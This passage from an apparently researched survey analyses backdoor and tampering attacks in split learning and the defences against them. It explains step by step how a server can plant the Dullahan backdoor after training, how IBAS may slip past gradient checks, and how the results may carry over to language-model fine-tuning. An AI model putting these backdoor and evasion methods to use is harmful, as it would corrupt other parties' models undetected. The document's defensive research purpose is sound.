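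The results for the older attacks also need careful interpretation. In a ten-class test, a model that assigns every image to the target class has 10% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. Chronic Poisoning with WaNet matches these figures exactly, and the autoencoder with BadNet comes close. These models could no longer do their main task, so their high attack success rates aren't evidence of a working backdoor.

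Tajalli and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with their own autoencoder. Accuracy was normal, but the attack almost never succeeded. The autoencoder attack failed in both papers, but in different ways. Results for the surrogate client were more consistent, as it rarely worked on CIFAR-10 in either paper.

The disagreement over Chronic Poisoning is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10, while Xi and colleagues measured 38.74% with BadNet, though both used versions of ResNet18. The difference may arise because training against a discriminator is often unstable and sensitive to settings. Xi and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own, so their result is weak evidence that Chronic Poisoning necessarily ruins the model.

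### What the server still needs

IBAS requires the server to have the labels, so it applies to the two-part split but not the U-shaped one. The server also needs labelled data similar to the client's. Shabbir and colleagues note that the two datasets don't have to match exactly, and that having such data makes many kinds of attack on split learning much more feasible.

In these experiments, however, the server's data matched the client's unusually well. The client had 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the server had 10,000 others from the same collection. When the server had only 2,000, the attack still succeeded nearly 90% of the time. A server operator working with a hospital might struggle to find even 2,000 labelled scans of the right kind, and they would probably come from different machines and patients than the hospital's own scans.

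Xi and colleagues say their attack trains the client's layers for both the main task and the backdoor, but the objection from Tajalli and colleagues still applies. When the server replaces an activation, it returns the gradient for the replacement, and the client applies that gradient to a different, clean image. The server's layers train directly on the triggered activations. The backdoor could therefore be entirely in the server's layers, with the client's layers only passing the trigger on. An experiment could test this by putting the backdoor only in the server's layers and leaving the client's alone.

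### A backdoor added after training

Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024) did almost exactly this in *Dullahan*. Their setting was harder because they used a U-shaped split, so the server lacked the labels as well as the images. The server follows the protocol throughout training, only recording what it receives, and adds the backdoor afterwards by editing its own layers.

The attack has four steps.

1. **Build a surrogate.** The server trains a discriminator to tell the client's recorded activations from the surrogate's, and trains the surrogate to fool it. In feature-space hijacking, the client's layers move towards a network on the server. Here the surrogate moves towards the client, so the server doesn't need to send false gradients.
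2. **Find the trigger's effect.** The server runs its own images through the surrogate with and without the trigger. It picks the positions in the activation that change most, 50 by default, and records their average values when the trigger is present.
3. **Find a substitute for the label.** The server sorts its layers' outputs into as many clusters as there are classes. It then runs its own images of the target class through the surrogate and its layers to see which cluster they fall nearest to. The centre of that cluster serves as the target.
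4. **Edit the server's layers.** The server trains its layers to turn activations with the trigger pattern into the target output. At the same time, it trains them to keep giving the original outputs for the activations it recorded from the client.

The server minimises ‖f_s(h_trigger) − c‖, which creates the backdoor, together with ‖f_s(h) − o‖, which preserves the model's normal behaviour. Here c is the centre of the target cluster, h is a recorded activation, and o is the output the honestly trained layers gave for h.

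Pu and colleagues tested the attack with a white 4 × 4 square as the trigger. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for three image networks.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 75.4 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 79.4 |
| VGG16 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 81.4 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.18 points. Pu and colleagues also tested the attack when the server did not know the client's architecture. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded about 70% of the time with ResNet50 and 75% with ResNeXt50, even when the client held ten layers.

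These results answer the main objection to server-side backdoors, at least for these networks. The client's layers received only genuine gradients throughout training, yet they still passed on enough of the trigger for the server's layers to detect it.

The surrogate didn't have to be very accurate either. When the researchers replaced the real client's layers with it in one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 81.30% to 55.48%, but the backdoor still worked on three-quarters of triggered images. If a client fine-tunes a public language model, the server may start with a better surrogate because it can download the original weights.

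The attack still depends on favourable conditions. The server needs to know the number of classes and have labelled examples of the target class. The server's 5,000 or 6,000 images came from the same collections as the client's. The client's last part was a single linear layer, so the server's outputs were close to final predictions and fell into distinct clusters. If the client kept more layers at the end, the clusters might be less distinct.

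The success rate could also vary widely with the number of positions the server used for the trigger pattern. With ResNeXt50 on MNIST, it ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%. The server can't run the real client's layers on a triggered image, so it would have trouble finding out how many positions work best.

Adding random noise to the client's training images didn't reliably weaken the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 68.5% to 86.5% across two levels of noise and three networks, and in some cases it was higher than without noise. The stronger noise alone lowered the models' accuracy by six or seven points.

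In the Dullahan attack, the server alters no activation, gradient or label during training, so a client could check every message and find nothing wrong. Pu and colleagues recommend that clients inspect the server's layers after training, but clients can do this only if the server hands those layers over. Otherwise, a client can test the model only by sending it inputs, without knowing the trigger. The server could also edit its layers after passing such a test.

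## Can clients and servers detect each other's tampering?

Servers and clients can each detect some kinds of tampering, at least in the small models tested so far. Servers have cut the success rate of client backdoors to about the level expected without a backdoor, but every method assumes that most clients are honest or most training examples are clean. Clients can quickly catch a server that has abandoned the agreed task, but a server that tampers while still training the model for that task is harder to catch. Clients also can't detect a backdoor added after training by checking the gradients the server sent them.

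### Comparing changes in the server's layers

Pigeon-SL chooses between groups of clients by their loss on clean examples, which may not change when a group has learned a backdoor. SafeSplit, a defence by Rieger and colleagues, instead checks the weights for signs of a backdoor. In a U-shaped split where clients take turns, the server saves a copy of its own layers after each turn and compares the copies from the last N turns, where N is the number of clients.

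1. **Frequency analysis.** The server computes the change in its weights during each turn, B_i − B_{i−1}, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an array of numbers as a sum of waves. The array 1, 2, 3, 4 consists mostly of slow waves, while 1, 4, 1, 4 contains a strong fast one. The server keeps the slow waves, measures how far each turn's result lies from the others, and adds up the N/2 + 1 smallest distances. A high total means that the client changed the layers in an unusual way.
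2. **Rotational distance.** The server treats each stored version as one long vector and measures the angle between versions, θ = arccos(B_i · B_j / ‖B_i‖‖B_j‖). If two weights move from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the angle is about 16 degrees, and doubling the new weights to (8, 6) doesn't change it. The server adds up the smallest angles for each version, works out how fast this total changes from one turn to the next, and divides by 2π.
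3. **Selection.** A version passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both measures.
4. **Rollback.** If the latest version fails, the server steps back through the earlier ones until it finds one that passes. The next client starts from that version and the client-side layers that go with it.

Both measures rest on the idea that a backdoor contradicts what honest clients have taught the model, so planting one takes large and unusual changes. The case for looking at low frequencies is weaker. Rieger and colleagues cite research showing that networks learn low frequencies first, but that research is about how smoothly a network's output varies with its input. It isn't clear whether this applies to the order of numbers in a weight matrix, since the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

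The main tests used ten clients, two of them malicious. The semantic backdoor was meant to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. The other backdoors used a small rectangle as the trigger. The accuracy figures without the defence are for models under attack.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, SafeSplit (%) | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, SafeSplit (%) |
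|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Traffic signs, rectangle | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

For comparison, one clean CIFAR-10 model classified 10.5% of the images with a rectangle as the target class, partly because the rectangle hides some of the picture.

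SafeSplit assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. With ten clients, the six stored versions with the lowest scores on each measure pass it, so at least two pass both and the server always has a version to return to. But four of the ten versions fail each measure even when every client is honest, so the server probably discards some honest work. In a run without an attack, accuracy after 50 rounds was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

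Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew both measures and tried to keep their scores low. None of these attackers' backdoors worked against the defence. An attempt to hide the backdoor in the client's last layers, which the server can't inspect, also failed, but it failed without the defence too. The gap between honest and malicious scores narrowed as the model neared its final accuracy, so Rieger and colleagues advise stopping training at that point.

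### Checking whether the parties agree

In vertical split learning, the server can check whether the parties' activations for a record are consistent with each other. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *VFLIP*, which they describe as the first backdoor defence designed for such systems.

Suppose a shop, a phone company and an insurer all supply data to a bank's credit-scoring model. During training, a malicious shop adds its trigger only to its data on customers labeled "safe". Once the model is in use, the shop adds the trigger to its data on a customer whose phone and insurance records resemble those of people who default, a combination that never occurred in training.

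To detect it, the server trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input. It learns from the activations that the parties sent during the last pass through the training data. For each new record, the server uses party j's activation to predict party i's and measures the error:

s_{j→i} = ‖ĥ_{j→i} − h_i‖

Here h_i is the activation that party i sent and ĥ_{j→i} is the prediction. An error above party i's threshold counts as one vote against party i. The server removes a party's activation if there are more than N/2 votes against that party, where N is now the number of parties. The autoencoder then reconstructs all the activations from the remaining ones, and the server uses the reconstruction to make its prediction.

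Cho and colleagues reported that this reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. They assume that fewer than half the parties are malicious, but the voting rule is stricter than this assumption suggests. With four parties, removing one requires votes from all three others. With eight, it requires votes from five of the other seven, so if three are malicious and their activations are consistent with each other, all five honest parties must vote against each attacker to remove it. With only two parties, as in VILLAIN's main experiments, there can never be enough votes to remove either one.

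The later tests in *SecureSplit* fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, with VFLIP as the defense, five attacks succeeded 9% to 17% of the time when one of four clients was malicious, and 21% to 39% of the time when three of eight were.

### Filtering out training examples

VFLIP acts when the model makes a prediction. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL, both from 2026, instead try to remove poisoned examples during training, so that the server never learns the trigger.

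In SecureSplit, the server joins all the parties' activations for an example into one vector. It compresses these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It then expands them with a polynomial transformation of the coordinates, meant to exaggerate small differences. The server takes the median in each dimension as the centre and finds the smallest radius R around it within which at least half the examples lie.

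Keeping only half would waste a lot of honest data, so the server enlarges the radius:

R_adp = (1 + 1/(α + σ)) R

Here σ is the variance of the transformed activations and α is a constant, 1.5 by default. The radius grows by half if the variance is 0.5 but by only a tenth if it is 8.5, because a large variance may be a sign of poisoning. The server discards every example outside the enlarged radius.

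The transformation makes the defense much more effective. When the server applied the adaptive radius to the original activations, VILLAIN succeeded 67% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 6% for the full method. When the server compressed the activations with principal component analysis, a simpler method than UMAP, VILLAIN succeeded 25% of the time.

SecureSplit compares training examples, not clients, so it needs most examples to be clean but doesn't need most clients to be honest. Attack success rates stayed at or below 10% with as few as two clients, and below 10% when the attacker poisoned as many as 10% of the activations.

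However, the method uses one centre for all classes, so the server might discard untampered examples of a rare disease if they lie far from that centre. The four test datasets provide little evidence about this risk because they were all image collections with roughly equal classes.

*ProtoGuard-SL* reduces the problem by comparing each example only with others that have the same label, which requires the server to hold the labels. The server computes a prototype for each class, p_c, by taking the median of its activations in each dimension. It then describes every activation by its cosine similarity to each prototype:

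v_k = [cos(E_k, p_1), …, cos(E_k, p_C)]

E_k is the joined activation for example k and C is the number of classes. An honest picture of a cat should be very similar to the cat prototype, fairly similar to the dog prototype and less similar to the truck prototype. The server takes the median of these descriptions for each class and ranks the examples by how far they lie from it. It keeps an example if

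(number of examples in the class at least as far from the median + 1) / (class size + 1) > α

This α is the share of each class that the server discards. Its default is 0.5, so the server discards about half of every class even when there is no attack. The table shows how the choice of α affected the defence against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10.

| Share of each class discarded (α) | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
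|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 57 |

The poison rate could explain the sudden improvement between 0.3 and 0.5. The attacker poisoned 5% of the activations, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. If the 5% refers to the whole training set and the attacker put its triggers only on the target class, half of that class was poisoned. Discarding 50% of the class could then remove all the poisoned examples, but discarding 30% could not. An attacker that poisoned well over half the class would control its median, and the server might then keep the poisoned examples and discard the honest ones.

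Filters of this kind also can't protect a model from a client that trains honestly and falsifies its activations only at prediction time, because such a client leaves no poisoned examples to remove.

### How the server's checks compare

The table shows one CIFAR-10 result for each defence, first without it and then with it. VFLIP's figures come from the tests in *SecureSplit*, and the others come from the papers that introduced those defences.

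| Defence | Attack | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSplit | Semantic backdoor | 59.3 → 0.0 | 66.6 → 62.7 | Sequential clients, most of them honest |
| VFLIP | VILLAIN | 76 → 17 | 84 → 76 | More than two parties, most of them honest |
| SecureSplit | VILLAIN | 76 → 6 | 84 → 85 | Mostly clean training examples |
| ProtoGuard-SL | VILLAIN | 92 → 6 | 80 → 83 | Labels at the server; mostly clean examples in each class |

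SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL also worked against the attack by He and colleagues and against BadVFL. On CIFAR-10, SecureSplit reduced the two attacks' success rates to 7% and 4%, and ProtoGuard-SL reduced them to 5% and 3%. *SecureSplit* also tests an attacker who has full knowledge of the filter, and that attacker's success rate fell from 79% to 8%. The main experiments in *ProtoGuard-SL* cover only the three known attacks.

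Defences have tended to do worse in other researchers' tests. In *ProtoGuard-SL*'s tests on CIFAR-10, VILLAIN still succeeded 35% of the time against VFLIP, which also cut clean accuracy from 80% to 65%. *SecureSplit* tested SafeSplit in a U-shaped split, with its original configuration of ten clients with two attackers. SafeSplit reduced attack success from 94% to 32% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 23% on MNIST, whereas Rieger and colleagues had never measured more than 5% with SafeSplit. An adapted version of SecureSplit reduced the success rates of the same attacks to 4% and 5%, respectively.

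Each of these less favourable results comes from a paper that promotes a rival defence, and the older method may not have been tuned as carefully as the rival. Even so, the very low success rates in the original papers are probably optimistic. Nobody outside the original teams appears to have tested the two newest defences.

### Sending the server false labels

Rieger and colleagues left malicious servers out of their study, arguing that a server's operator is identifiable and has a reputation to protect. A client that doesn't want to rely on the operator's reputation has to judge the server by the gradients it returns.

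*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) found that, on MNIST, a client could not detect tampering by checking whether its own activations were still useful for the task. A simple classifier trained on those activations was 92.1% accurate when the server was honest and 91.5% accurate when the server trained on random labels.

In SplitGuard, the client occasionally sends the server a batch with deliberately wrong labels. An honest server's gradient depends on the label. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the error for that class is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 with the true label and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 with a false one. The second error is nine times as large and has the opposite sign, so the gradient changes in both size and direction.

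The loss in feature-space hijacking doesn't contain the label, so changing the label makes no difference to the gradient.

The client sorts the gradients for its first layer into a set F from the mislabelled batches and a set R from the ordinary ones, and splits R at random into R₁ and R₂. For any two sets, θ is the angle between their summed gradients and d is the difference between their average sizes. The client then computes

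S = [θ(F,R) d(F,R) − θ(R₁,R₂) d(R₁,R₂)] / [d(F,R) + d(R₁,R₂) + ε]

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two random halves of the ordinary gradients differ by an angle of 0.2 radians and a size of 0.05. If the mislabelled gradients differ from the ordinary ones by 1 radian and 0.8, S is about 0.93. If they differ by only 0.2 and 0.05, S is zero. A sigmoid function turns these values into scores of about 0.999 and 0.5, and in the experiments a score below 0.9 was a sign of hijacking.

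SplitGuard detected the hijacking server in all 100 runs on each of four image datasets. The client ignores the gradients from mislabelled batches, but an honest server trains on them as if the labels were correct. Mislabelling a tenth of the batches had no consistent effect on accuracy. SplitGuard increased the time for each pass through CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds.

False alarms were the main problem, and they were more common on harder datasets, where a model early in training has learned little that a false label could contradict. On MNIST, the angle between mislabelled and ordinary gradients was about 60 degrees larger than the angle between two sets of ordinary gradients, but on the CIFAR datasets it was only about 10 degrees larger.

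### Checking gradients without changing the data

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma et al., 2023) showed that adaptive attackers can defeat some checks of this kind, including SplitGuard. The paper proposed a passive alternative, the Gradients Scrutinizer, which examines the gradients from ordinary training and sends no false labels.

The Gradients Scrutinizer checks whether examples with the same label have more similar gradients than examples with different labels. If an untrained model gives each of three classes a probability of one-third, the errors in its scores are (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for any example of the first class and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for any example of the second. The cosine similarity between these errors is therefore 1 for two examples of the same class and −0.5 for one example from each class. Some of this difference remains after the gradient passes back through the server's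 layers. A hijacking server's loss ignores the label, so gradients should be about as similar between classes as within them.

The client computes a score from the gap between the two average similarities, the overlap between their distributions, and how closely a smooth curve fits each set of similarities over time. Fu and colleagues report that this catches feature-space hijacking, as well as the adaptive attack that evades SplitGuard and four further attacks designed to evade the new check.

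However, the score has seven settings to tune. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen et al., 2023) argues that this makes the method fragile and replaces it with a standard outlier test. Before training begins, the client trains a copy of the whole network on about 1% of its data, which takes seven or nine batches in the main experiments. The gradients from this short run serve as examples of honest gradients.

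The client then compares each gradient from the server with these examples using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. If honest gradients typically lie 1 unit from their neighbours and a new gradient lies 5 units from its own, the new gradient scores about 5, while an ordinary one scores about 1. The client stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

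SplitOut detected every run of feature-space hijacking, of the adaptive attack on SplitGuard, and of the 2023 backdoor by Yu and colleagues. The table compares its false alarms with those of SplitGuard under several decision rules. The fast rule uses one score, and the voting rule combines many. The second figure in each cell shows how far the hijacking server got through the first pass over the data before the client detected it.

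| Dataset | SplitGuard, fast rule: false alarms / time (%) | SplitGuard, voting rule: false alarms / time (%) | SplitOut: false alarms / time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 / 1.6 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9 / 1.6 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 / 11 | 2 / 70 | 2 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 / 12 | 11 / 65 | 14 / 1.3 |

SplitOut's detection times correspond to about ten batches, so the client caught the server almost as soon as the client had enough gradients to decide. False alarms could still be a serious problem. If one server in 100 is malicious, a client with a 14% false-alarm rate would flag that server and about 14 of the 99 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 15 would be genuine. The rate fell to zero when the client used more data for its preliminary training, but this required more computation.

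The client also needs a reasonable idea of the server's architecture. When the client's copy of the server's model had four blocks of layers and the real model had six, SplitOut still caught every hijacking attempt, but the client had to train on more than half its data to bring false alarms on the CIFAR datasets close to zero. Training on that much data takes much of the computation that split learning is supposed to save the client.

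### A server that still trains the agreed task

All three methods compare the server's behaviour with honest training on the task. A server that abandons the task is easy to catch because its gradients come from an unrelated loss. If the server trains for both the task and its attack, the task loss makes the gradients depend on the labels again and brings them closer to honest ones.

Averaging the hijacking loss with the ordinary loss was not enough to hide feature-space hijacking in either Erdoğan team's tests. SplitGuard still detected all the attacks, although its scores rose towards those of an honest server. SplitOut detected 98% to 100% of them.

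A server could give the hijacking loss less weight, but it would then learn less about the client's images. When Erdoğan and colleagues gave the hijacking loss a weight of 0.01 in their SplitGuard experiments, the reconstructed images looked random. A server planting a backdoor may not face the same trade-off, since its attack requires the model to learn the task and doesn't require reconstructing anything.

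IBAS is a good example because it keeps the ordinary loss and usually replaces only one activation in a batch of 32. The other 31 gradients are the same as an honest server with the same weights would return, unless the server's layers mix information between examples. Mislabelled batches would still produce the strong response that SplitGuard looks for. The Gradients Scrutinizer compares pairs of examples, and only 31 of the 496 pairs in a batch of 32, or about 6%, include the replaced one.

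Xi and colleagues argue for this reason that IBAS escapes such checks, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does. The papers on the three detectors predate IBAS. All the attacks in the SplitOut experiments train the client's layers to imitate another network, and Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attack might be harder to detect.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. Late in training, when the model is usually confident and correct, the gradient for the replaced activation could be several times larger than the others. A client that examined each example's gradient separately might notice this, though a difficult or mislabelled image would also produce a large gradient. SplitOut may also classify honest gradients as outliers at this stage, because its honest examples come from the start of training.

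Dullahan, the attack by Pu and colleagues, gives these checks nothing to find, because the server adds the backdoor only after honest training.

### Noise, encryption and signatures

Some systems add random noise to activations or gradients to protect privacy. This is often called differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one record can affect the result. The noise gives little protection against backdoors. On CIFAR-10, it reduced VILLAIN's success rate from 76% to 57% in the *SecureSplit* tests and from 92% to 77% in the *ProtoGuard-SL* tests. Rieger and colleagues found that noise failed to stop their backdoor and reduced clean accuracy.

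A trigger survives the noise because it is nearly the same in every poisoned example, while the noise differs each time. Averaging over 500 examples shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 22 but does not shrink the trigger.

Adding noise on the client's side works no better against a hijacking server. Erdoğan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the client added noise to the gradients it received. The server needed more iterations but still reconstructed the images accurately. They suggest the delay could help by giving a detector like SplitGuard more time to detect the attack.

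Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading messages between client and server, and authenticated encryption also lets the receiver detect changes made in transit. Neither protects against a dishonest client or server, which holds the keys and can encrypt a false tensor as easily as a true one.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read. This would make it much harder for the server to build a surrogate from the client's activations, as it does in Dullahan. But the server could still run the wrong computation on the encrypted data. It would also have difficulty using SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL, which need to compare activations, so encryption could make it easier for a malicious client to avoid detection.

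A digital signature proves who signed a tensor and that nobody has changed it since. In SafeSplit, each client signs the layers it passes to the next one, which stops an outsider from substituting other weights. But Rieger and colleagues point out that a malicious client can replace the weights before passing them on, and its signature on the false weights would be valid. A client's or server's signature on a false activation or gradient would also be valid. Signatures also can't show what a server did with an activation after receiving it.

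If the parties keep signed messages, an investigator who finds a false tensor after an attack can establish who sent it, and the sender can't plausibly deny it. But detecting a false tensor usually requires repeating the computation with the sender's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could let a client show that it ran the prescribed layers correctly without revealing its data, though it wouldn't show that the data or labels were genuine.

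## Do the client–server results carry over to language models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of activation or gradient tampering between a client and a server that fine-tune a language model together, so the answer has to come from related evidence. That evidence suggests that a malicious server would find attacks easier than it does with images, because it often has the initial weights of the client's layers. A malicious client would also face one fewer obstacle, because it holds its own labels. But several published attacks and defences rely on a fixed set of classes, and researchers would have to redesign them for generated text.

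### What researchers have tested

In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues use an asterisk to mark methods that were designed for language models or have been tested on them. They mark three attacks, BiSR, TAG and LAMP, all of which try to recover private text. They mark none of the 13 papers they cite for specific poisoning and backdoor attacks, and none of the main methods for detecting tampering, which are SplitGuard, the Gradients Scrutinizer, SplitOut and SafeSplit. They describe the unmarked methods as transferable to language models in theory.

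The asterisks are incomplete. UnSplit, a reconstruction attack first tested on images, has none, although Yao and Li adapted it to six language models in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*. But newer papers on split fine-tuning also focus on privacy. The server in *Gradient Mirage* (2026) follows the protocol and only tries to reconstruct the client's text, and Jin and colleagues also study reconstruction.

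Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a system in which the client mixes decoys with its real activations. The client's loss ignores the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero, and the server could pick out the real rows every time. This privacy result also matters for detecting tampering, because a client that hides test inputs among its real ones has to make them look real in the gradients as well as in the activations. Otherwise, the server can identify the test inputs and behave honestly only on those.

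Researchers have mostly ruled out tampering by assumption. Chen, Qin and colleagues, who invented BiSR, consider an honest server especially realistic for language models because training them is expensive. Yao and Li exclude manipulated gradients, arguing that these would make the model worse and the client would notice. The image experiments don't support Yao and Li's argument. IBAS usually lowered the model's accuracy by less than three points, and the server in Dullahan sent no false gradients.

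The same assumption limits VFLAIR-LLM, the open library by Gu and colleagues. Their benchmark covers three attacks that reconstruct inputs, two that infer labels, and nine defences. The tasks range from sentiment classification with BERT, a small older model, to mathematics with Mistral and programming with CodeLlama. The attacker is always the company that provides the model, which knows all the weights, including the client's, but follows the protocol. The benchmark contains no malicious clients, poisoning or backdoors.

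Gu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with LoRA resists privacy attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning. The average difference was only 0.014 on a combined score for privacy and accuracy that runs up to 1, and it came from a single task with BERT. The finding probably isn't relevant to tampering, because a small gain in privacy doesn't show that an adapter is harder to corrupt.

### A near-copy of the client's layers

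To plant backdoors in image models, the server had to train a surrogate for the client's layers on similar data. With a language model, the client usually starts from published weights or from layers supplied by the server's owner. The server then has an exact copy of the client's layers at the start of training, and the question is how quickly that copy goes out of date.

BiSR gives the best evidence that the copy stays useful. The attack has three parts.

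1. The server runs text of its own through the original, unmodified client layers and trains a decoder to turn the resulting activations back into text. It then applies the decoder to the client's real activations.
2. In a U-shaped split, the client sends the server a gradient computed with its last layers. The server searches for labels that would produce the same gradient in its copy of those layers.
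3. The server adjusts its reconstruction until its copy of the client's first layers produces activations close to the ones the client sent.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 2 7B while the client fine-tuned it with LoRA. They also ran the first part of the attack with a copy of the client's layers that had the right structure but not the pre-trained weights. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the original text the reconstruction contains in the right order. A perfect reconstruction scores 100.

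| Client's text | Decoder alone, no pre-trained weights | Decoder alone, pre-trained weights | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 65.1 | 92.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 42.3 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| Everyday practical questions | 32.6 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia | 47.2 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

The first two columns of scores show how much the original weights help the server. They added more than 40 points on every dataset except the programming tasks, which looked least like the news articles the decoder was trained on. They helped less with GPT-2 large, an older model, adding 3 to 20 points. With a third model, ChatGLM3, they made the decoder slightly worse on the programming tasks.

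Further training by the client did little to protect it. Chen and colleagues let the client fine-tune its own layers for up to 24,000 steps on other data before the attack began, and the full attack's score stayed between 92 and 96. They also attacked Vicuna, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, using only the original Llama 2 weights, and the score was 96.5. They suggest, based on a comparison with image models, that this persistence may be specific to language models.

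Yao and Li, by contrast, concluded that split learning usually protects the text. Their version of UnSplit alternates between adjusting its guess of the input and its guess of the client's current weights. With one transformer layer of GPT-2 on the client, it recovered 82.6% of the tokens in the first training step, when the server knew the weights exactly, but only 0.4% in the second. For Llama 2, the figures were 36.1% and 0.9%.

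However, a single training step can't have made the original weights a bad copy. Yao and Li used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.000005, and its first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. The failure more likely comes from the search for the input and the weights. Yao and Li trace it partly to dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero during training. When they turned dropout off, UnSplit recovered more than 80% of GPT-2's tokens in the second step.

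They also blame layer normalisation, arguing that the server doesn't know the averages these layers accumulate from the client's data. This explanation is doubtful because standard layer normalisation calculates new averages for each token and doesn't store them.

Yao and Li left out attacks that, like BiSR, train a decoder, because they thought the server would need text similar to the client's. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the decoder on one dataset and attacking another. Scores ranged from 39 to 97, so similar text helps a lot, but the server can often recover much of the client's data without it. Together, the two papers show that recovering the client's exact weights is hard, but that a server often doesn't need them to recover the data.

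A backdoor probably doesn't need exact weights either. Dullahan's backdoor usually worked even with a fairly inaccurate surrogate, and one that starts from the client's own original weights should do better. BiSR shows only that such a surrogate is good enough for reading ordinary text, not that it predicts how the client's layers will respond to a trigger. A small experiment could test this.

A malicious client can benefit in the same way if the whole base model is public. Unlike VILLAIN's attacker, a client fine-tuning a public Llama model could download the starting weights of the server's layers and calculate roughly how those layers would respond to a false activation. Clients in split learning usually lack a machine large enough to run these layers, but an attacker could rent one. If the vendor keeps its weights secret, only the server has this advantage.

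Clients could try to make the server's copy less accurate. DualGuard, a defence that Liu and colleagues describe, aims to prevent reconstruction by training the client's layers locally before split training starts, so that they differ more from the original weights. The same change might spoil a surrogate used for a backdoor, but BiSR still succeeded after 24,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the change would have to be deliberate and fairly large.

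### Frozen weights and small adapters

LoRA should make sabotage by a client easier to undo than it was in the small image classifiers. The server's original matrices stay frozen, so the server can recover the original model by deleting the corrupted adapters, although this would also discard the honest clients' training.

Freezing does not constrain a malicious server, because the client relies on the server's claim that the weights are frozen. But if the server's layers never change, as in the protocol by Jin and colleagues, they should always give nearly the same output for the same activations, so the client could check the server by repeating an earlier message and comparing the answers. If the model is public, the client could also pay someone else to calculate the correct output. A server that recognised a test could still return the correct output for it and tamper with other responses.

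An adapter can hold a backdoor. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, planted one in language models trained by ordinary federated learning, and it worked about as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. But they mostly used unusually large adapters, of ranks 512 and 1,024, because smaller ones trained poorly in their setting. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 1,024 has 8.4 million trainable numbers, 128 times as many as one of rank 8. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the small adapters common in split fine-tuning could hold the same backdoor.

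### Who has the labels

Much of the research on client backdoors studies clients that have no labels. In most split fine-tuning of language models, each client holds complete texts and therefore has the labels. A malicious client can write examples in which a trigger phrase leads to the response it wants, then train on them while following the protocol. The vertical attacks remain relevant only where one party holds part of a record and another holds the label, for example when a bank uses a language model to classify customers from text held by several companies.

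A U-shaped split gives some protection against a malicious server by ruling out attacks that need the labels, such as IBAS. But hiding the labels is less effective for text than for images, because a server that reconstructs the text with BiSR also recovers the labels. The server could then use its copy of the client's last layers to calculate its own loss, and train its middle layers on both that loss and the client's gradients. Each component of this attack exists, but nobody appears to have combined them.

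### Generated text has no single target class

An image backdoor usually makes the model choose one class out of ten or so. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and a useful malicious response may require dozens of choices that depend on the user's question. This makes some of the published methods hard to transfer:

- MISA moves each activation towards the average for its class, but free text has no classes to average over.
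- Dullahan's target is the centre of one cluster of outputs, which can't represent an advertisement that has to fit many different answers.
- VILLAIN tests whether records belong to the target class, which is meaningless if there isn't one.

The results should carry over more directly when the language model is a classifier, because an attack then has a clear target class and its success rate means the same thing as it does for images. Three of the seven tasks in VFLAIR-LLM's main benchmark are classification tasks, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

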